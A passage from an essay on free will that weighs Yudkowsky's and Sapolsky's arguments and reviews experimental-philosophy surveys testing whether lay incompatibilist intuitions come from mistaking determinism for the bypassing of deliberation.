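Yudkowsky also argues that events have long causal histories and no single true cause. His parents' advice, natural selection and his own decision can all have caused the rescue. He could be its sole ultimate source only if he had chosen his whole life before any of it had influenced him. Even time travel would not make this possible, because a woman who went back and built herself out of atoms would already have a personality when she did so.

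This answers the claim that the rescuer's decision can't be his own if something else caused it. But screening off doesn't distinguish him from a manipulated agent. The neuroscientists in Case 1 press their button before Plum starts to reason, so from then on the state of his brain and surroundings screens off the button, just as the rescuer's own state screens off his parents. The same is true of Sally after her operation, and of Ernie. By this test, all three are the source of what they do, so Yudkowsky seems committed to the hard line. One commenter on the essay recalls him saying elsewhere that a person could be responsible for a deed even if someone had created that person seconds earlier to commit it.

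Another of Yudkowsky's arguments works less well against Diana. He says that the people who wrote the superhero comics the man read as a child didn't decide for him, because they never imagined this exact situation or agonised over it. But Diana did work out exactly what Ernie would do. Yudkowsky could still say that her calculation doesn't replace Ernie's deliberation, since Ernie's action depends on how he weighs his reasons.

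Strawson and Yudkowsky agree that nobody creates himself from nothing. Strawson concludes that true moral responsibility is impossible, while Yudkowsky concludes that the feeling of choosing freely was never good evidence that anyone could. He instead takes the feeling to mean that a person can carry out several actions without interference and is still judging which to take. This makes good sense of the feeling, but it doesn't settle whether someone who rescues another person deserves a reward, and Yudkowsky's essay doesn't address that question.

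### Sapolsky's argument from biology

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* (2023) that science leaves no room for free will. In the review *Do We Have Free Will?*, Rome (2025) quotes him as saying that a brain produces a behaviour because of "the determinism that came just before", which had earlier causes, "all the way down". Sapolsky concedes that Libet's experiments show only that some measures of brain activity have moderate predictive power in fairly artificial circumstances, and he doesn't rest his argument on them.

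A compatibilist can accept every link in Sapolsky's chain, since the shopper's deliberation is one of them. Daniel Dennett made a related reply to Caruso in their published debate, *Just Deserts* (Dennett and Caruso, 2021). He says that everyone alive is extraordinarily lucky, since most living things have died childless but none of our ancestors did. As a result, we have evolved into creatures that are "not just lucky but skilled". On this view, someone who was lucky to acquire self-control still has it, and we can fairly expect more of her than of someone who lacks it.

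Biology can help identify people whose self-control is damaged, and compatibilists also treat such damage as an excuse. But it can't settle whether someone deserves blame for failing to use a skill she was lucky to acquire. Sapolsky's evidence makes step 4 of Strawson's argument more vivid by showing how much is in place before anyone makes a choice, but the dispute is about step 2. Dennett's reply gives us a reason to treat skilled and unskilled people differently, but a sceptic can agree with that and still deny that anyone deserves to suffer.

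### What sceptics accept and what they deny

Many free will sceptics accept that deliberation works. In *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* (Carroll, 2026), the physicist and podcast host Sean Carroll says that Caruso doesn't deny that people make choices, and that the two are not far apart on substance. In *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026), Caruso rejects fatalism and moral passivity. He argues that people can give up the idea that anyone ultimately deserves what they get and still keep love, virtue and creativity, and that giving it up would make them more compassionate.

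These sceptics deny basic desert, even in a case like the island murderer's. Carroll and Caruso may describe Plum's brain in the same way, but whether Plum deserves punishment that would do no good is more than a dispute about words.

Sceptics can still accept forward-looking blame, as Caruso and Pereboom do in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*. For example, they can ask Plum why he killed White, whether he thinks it was right, and what he intends to change. They can also detain him if he is dangerous. Pereboom thinks potential victims' right to protect themselves helps to justify such demands.

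These practices depend on deliberation affecting what a person does. If Plum's answers had no connection with what he did next, asking him to reconsider would be pointless. Sceptics who want to reform him therefore need the central argument's conclusion, that determinism works through his deliberation, as much as compatibilists do.

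## Whether people mistake determinism for the bypassing of deliberation

Many people who have never studied the free will debate seem to think that, in a deterministic world, deliberation would have no effect on what people do. If that is the only reason determinism worries them, the central argument should remove the worry. It answers only part of the worry for anyone who would still be troubled after accepting that their deliberation affects what they do.

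Philosophers also care which of these is true because both sides in the free will debate say that common sense supports them. Kane writes that most people start out as incompatibilists and that philosophers have to talk them out of it. Dennett says that people ordinarily hold someone responsible without caring whether he could have done otherwise. Since the early 2000s, researchers have used questionnaires to test such claims.

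### Abstract and concrete questions

In *Surveying Freedom*, an early survey, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) asked students to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at a particular time in 2195, and he does. Most students thought such a computer was impossible, but the team asked them to suppose it existed. 76 percent then said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will, and 83 percent of a separate group said he was to blame. In versions where he instead saved a child from a fire or went jogging, most students also said he acted freely.

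Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described two universes to undergraduates. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so John's decision to have French fries at lunch "had to happen", given the past. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. More than 90 percent of the students said our universe is more like B.

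The students then answered one of two questions about Universe A. Some read about Bill, who burns down his house and kills his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72 percent said he was fully morally responsible. The others were asked only whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86 percent said no.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill had distorted the first group's judgement. In a further experiment, students judging people in Universe A were more willing to hold a rapist responsible than a tax cheat. But Knobe later doubted this explanation in *Free Will and the Scientific Vision*. An analysis of 29 studies found that emotion had only a small effect, and patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotion gave the same pattern of answers as everyone else.

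Björnsson offers another explanation in *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency*. People hold someone responsible for an event when they see what that person cares about as an important part of its explanation. Which explanation they find important depends on what they have in mind. If lightning burns down a house, its owner may blame the lightning, while a fire engineer blames the missing lightning rod. Similarly, a description of Universe A directs attention to the beginning of the universe, and the story about Bill directs it back to Bill's motives. Björnsson repeated the experiment with 155 people, who answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Agreement that responsibility was possible averaged 2.37 for the abstract question and 3.58 for the one about Bill, and answers varied widely in both groups.

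### The bypassing hypothesis

Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, proposed that people who deny responsibility in a deterministic universe have misunderstood determinism. Some participants read about Universe A, and others about Universe C, which keeps restarting from the same conditions with the same laws, so that everyone makes the same decisions every time. The description of Universe C came from *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006).

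Participants then rated their agreement with two sets of statements on a six-point scale. The first were that people in this universe could have free will, could be fully morally responsible and deserved blame for the bad things they did. The second, about bypassing, were that what a person decides, wants or believes has no effect on what she does, and that she has no control over what she does. The more strongly people agreed with the bypassing statements, the less they agreed with the first set. The correlation was −0.734, where 0 would mean no such relationship and −1 a perfect one.

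Murray and Nahmias also used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. Suppose pupils who get a new textbook do more homework and score better in tests. If the textbook makes no difference to scores among pupils who do equal amounts of homework, it may have raised scores by getting pupils to do more homework. Similarly, Murray and Nahmias found that which universe people had read about no longer made a significant difference to their answers about free will and responsibility once the analysis took their bypassing answers into account. They concluded that the description of Universe A had led more people to infer bypassing, and that this had led them to deny free will.

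### Which belief comes first

Mediation analysis assumes an order of causes and can't establish it. In the textbook example, the book may have raised scores directly, and pupils who did well may then have come to enjoy the subject and done more homework. Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, report that Murray and Nahmias later tested the reverse order on their own data, with denial of free will and responsibility leading to the bypassing answers, and found that it fitted too.

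Rose and Nichols therefore ran a new study with 60 people, who answered the same statements about either Universe A or Universe B. The two orders make different predictions:

- **Bypassing first:** people who give the same bypassing answers should give similar answers about free will and responsibility, whichever universe they are considering.
- **Free will and responsibility first:** people who give the same answers about free will and responsibility should give similar bypassing answers, whichever universe they are considering.

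The evidence suggests that people first conclude that nobody in Universe A is free or responsible, and then agree that what people want there has no effect. A computer search through possible causal models favoured this order, and a separate test found that the reverse order did not fit the data.

This is a reason to doubt the bypassing hypothesis, but not a strong one. The search is sure to find the right arrangement only with enough data, and 60 people is a small sample. Rose and Nichols also accept that an unmeasured cause might have produced both sets of answers.

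Murray and Nahmias had some better evidence, because they also tried to change what people believed about bypassing. When they added to the description of Universe A that it did not involve bypassing, people attributed more free will and responsibility. But 49 percent still gave bypassing answers, compared with 66 percent before. Rose and Nichols think many people resist the correction because they believe that nobody in Universe A makes decisions. If so, people may agree that decisions have no effect there because they think there are none, just as someone could agree that random events have no effect in a deterministic universe.

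To test this idea, they asked 95 people about one of three events in a determined universe:

| Event | Agreement that the apparent cause has no effect, from 1 to 7 | Said that such events don't happen there |
|---|---|---|
| **John decides to have French fries** | 4.75 | 47% |
| **John adds 39 and 6 in his head** | 3.50 | 12% |
| **An earthquake knocks over a tree** | 2.00 | 0% |

People who said that nobody makes decisions in this universe were also more likely to say that what people think and want has no effect on what they do. In a follow-up with 103 people, Rose and Nichols used more closely matched stories, one in which John orders French fries from a menu and one in which Mark works out that fries and a soda cost $6. Agreement that John had made a decision averaged 4.07 out of 6, and agreement that Mark had added the prices averaged 4.69. Agreement was still lower for the decision,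 but both averages were on the side of agreeing. So a large minority may think that determinism rules out deciding, but most people probably don't.

### What "no effect" might mean

Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, suspect that the bypassing statements are ambiguous. A marionette's strings control its movements in the sense that it would move differently if they did, but not in the sense of originating those movements, because the strings only pass on what the puppeteer's hands do. Similarly, someone who says that a person's wants have "no effect" in Universe A may mean only that the wants are not an independent starting point. In a deterministic universe they are not, and most incompatibilists think this matters.

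Björnsson and Pereboom asked 69 people whether they agreed with a clearer statement, that earlier events cause an agent's action by affecting her beliefs and wants, which in turn cause her to act. This is close to the central argument's conclusion. Agreement with this and a similar statement averaged 4.17 on what appears to be the same six-point scale, and only ten people disagreed or strongly disagreed. Their answers were also almost uncorrelated (0.12) with their answers about free will. If people denied free will because they thought determinism bypassed beliefs and wants, those who rejected this statement should have been much less willing to attribute free will.

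The survey was small, and a statement that spells out the whole causal chain may prompt people to agree with it. But the survey shows that people's responses to "what a person wants has no effect" are not a reliable test of whether they have misunderstood determinism.

### Computers

Knobe asked people to imagine a deterministic universe containing computers that use programs and data. Rose and Nichols report that people tended to reject the statement that the programs and data have no effect on what the computers do. They answered similarly about emotions and facial expressions. In other research, people said that whether a volcano erupts in a determined universe depends on the physical processes that come before it. Yet people tend to agree that what a person believes or wants has no effect on what she does in such a universe.

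People who answer like this have not confused determinism with fatalism about everything. The finding also counts against the view that "no effect" means "not an independent starting point", because a computer's program isn't an independent starting point either. Björnsson and Pereboom could reply that people think about independent starting points only when free will is in question, and nobody expects a computer to be one.

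Knobe's own explanation is that people have a special picture of human action, which he compares to a royal court. The advisers, who represent a person's beliefs and desires, argue for different actions. The monarch listens and then chooses freely, and nothing the advisers say causes the choice. A computer has no monarch, so its program directly causes its output. Fear likewise causes a grimace without anyone choosing it. On this picture, if earlier events caused every action, people would never act for reasons, and it would be natural to say that their beliefs and desires had no effect.

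This monarch is much like the self in Ismael's picture, which reaches into the physical world from outside. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that people feel they are outside physics, but Knobe's results are some evidence that many do. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Knobe adds that people think someone in a determined universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one. If a craving can cause a purchase directly, as fear causes a grimace, then only resisting it requires the monarch.

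The finding limits what a comparison between deciding and computing can achieve. Most people probably already accept that the traveller's phone would pick the bus because it compared the journeys, even in a deterministic universe, so showing them how the phone works doesn't correct a mistake about determinism. They doubt that a person decides in anything like the way a phone does, which the comparison assumes. To persuade them, a defender of the central argument has to give evidence for its premises, that deliberation is a physical process and that it produces action.

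The analogy with the phone can still help someone see what she disagrees with. If she accepts that the phone's comparison has an effect but denies that a determined person's does, determinism alone can't be her reason, since both are determined. She must think human deciding requires something more. Even if she refuses to call what John does with the menu "deciding", he still reads it, compares the dishes and orders the one he prefers, and he would order something else if there were no fries.

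### Failing to understand determinism

All these surveys assume that people understand the universes they read about. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, tested this in two studies, with plans that they had registered in advance. (Samuel Murray, who worked on these studies, is not the Dylan Murray who worked with Nahmias.) One study used Universes A and B, and the other used the supercomputer. Each participant rated four statements about one of three mistakes:

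- **Bypassing:** what John wants and believes has no effect on what he does.
- **Fatalism:** John will eat French fries no matter what. (This is the strong reading that the idle argument needs.)
- **Intrusion:** John could have decided differently even if everything leading up to his decision had been exactly the same. People who agree with this have read chance into a story that excludes it.

Of the 585 people who passed an ordinary comprehension check, 81 percent agreed with at least one of the mistaken statements they saw. The team acknowledged that this was a strict test, but even when they averaged each person's four answers, 70 percent failed.

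However, agreeing with some of the statements is not clearly a mistake. One is that it isn't up to John whether he eats fries. Anyone who accepts the consequence argument would agree with that, without thinking that determinism bypasses John's wants. The team later replied that people who agreed with this statement also tended to agree that wants and beliefs have no effect. But the statement about wants and beliefs may be ambiguous too, as Björnsson and Pereboom argued.

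The studies also cast doubt on the earlier results. In them, 58 percent of participants said that people in Universe A could be to blame when they did wrong, and 30 percent said they couldn't. In the original experiment, 86 percent said that nobody could be fully responsible. The wording and participants differed, so this was not an exact replication. The bypassing answers correlated only weakly with answers about free will in Universe A (−0.16), and more strongly in the supercomputer story (−0.53). The correlation for Universe A may be weak partly because nearly everyone agreed with some bypassing statement about it, which left little variation to measure.

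Intrusion was much more closely correlated with free will. In Universe A the correlation was 0.81, so the people who attributed free will to John were mostly those who thought he could have decided differently even if the past had been exactly the same. Their apparently compatibilist answers don't support compatibilism, because they had not imagined a deterministic universe.

Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, in *Do People Understand Determinism?*, then gave all three kinds of statement to 556 people. Each person had read one of seven descriptions of determinism from earlier research. On average, 69 percent agreed with the bypassing statements, 82 percent with the fatalist ones and 55 percent with the intrusion ones. Thirty-four percent made all three mistakes, and fewer than 3 percent made none.

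### Conflicting intuitions or no concept

Knobe and Samuel Murray discussed what to make of such answers on the Experimental Philosophy Blog in May 2025. Knobe argued that researchers should stop rewriting their stories to get answers that philosophers find more sensible. If some people surveyed about abortion said it sends the fetus's soul to hell, researchers might think this badly wrong but would still have learned what those people believe. In his view, surveys about determinism have likewise shown that people hold an extreme form of incompatibilism, on which even ordinary human agency would be impossible in a determined universe.

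Murray replied that many people contradict themselves. In one study, a fair number of participants agreed that a person would do the deed no matter what, but also that there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even with everything before his decision exactly the same. These same participants agreed that it made no sense to say he had made his own choice. Murray concluded that people who haven't taken a philosophy class have no concept of determinism, so there is no ordinary view of it for a survey to discover.

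Knobe answered that he also expects contradictions, because people have both compatibilist and incompatibilist intuitions. Philosophers start with the same conflict and may spend decades trying to resolve it, while most people never notice it. Murray agreed that inconsistent answers alone don't show that people lack a concept, and neither claimed to have settled the matter.

Knobe's view better explains the contrast between people and computers, which would be surprising if people were simply confused. Murray's better explains why some people say both that Jeremy will rob the bank no matter what and that he might not. Teaching people what determinism means and then asking them again could help decide between the two views. If Knobe is right, many people should still feel torn, as philosophers do, whereas much of the conflict should disappear if Murray is right.

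### How much lay intuition can count

Nahmias and colleagues suggest that a view most people share has "squatters' rights", meaning that its opponents have to argue against it, though it may still be false. Nadelhoffer and colleagues point out that a judgement about determinism supports a theory only if the person making it understands what determinism is, so a philosopher who claims this advantage has to show that people understood it. At present, neither compatibilists nor incompatibilists can safely claim that most people share their view.

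Surveys also matter more for some parts of the debate than for others. They can't settle whether deliberation causes action, which is a question for neuroscience and the theory of causation. Whether determinism implies bypassing is a question of logic, and philosophers on both sides agree that it doesn't. Lay judgement is more relevant to what "free will" means and what people want when they want free will, since a theory that ignored ordinary usage might describe something else.

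Even if the bypassing hypothesis is right about most people, it doesn't refute incompatibilism, because the consequence argument and the manipulation cases are consistent with a determined agent's deliberation producing her action. Understanding that deliberation can still produce action under determinism might change some people's minds, but it would probably not produce agreement. Murray and colleagues looked separately at participants who made neither the bypassing mistake nor the intrusion mistake, though many of them probably still gave fatalist answers. On a 1-to-7 scale, their agreement that people in the story could be morally responsible averaged 5.39, but their agreement that people could act of their own free will averaged 4.16, close to the midpoint.
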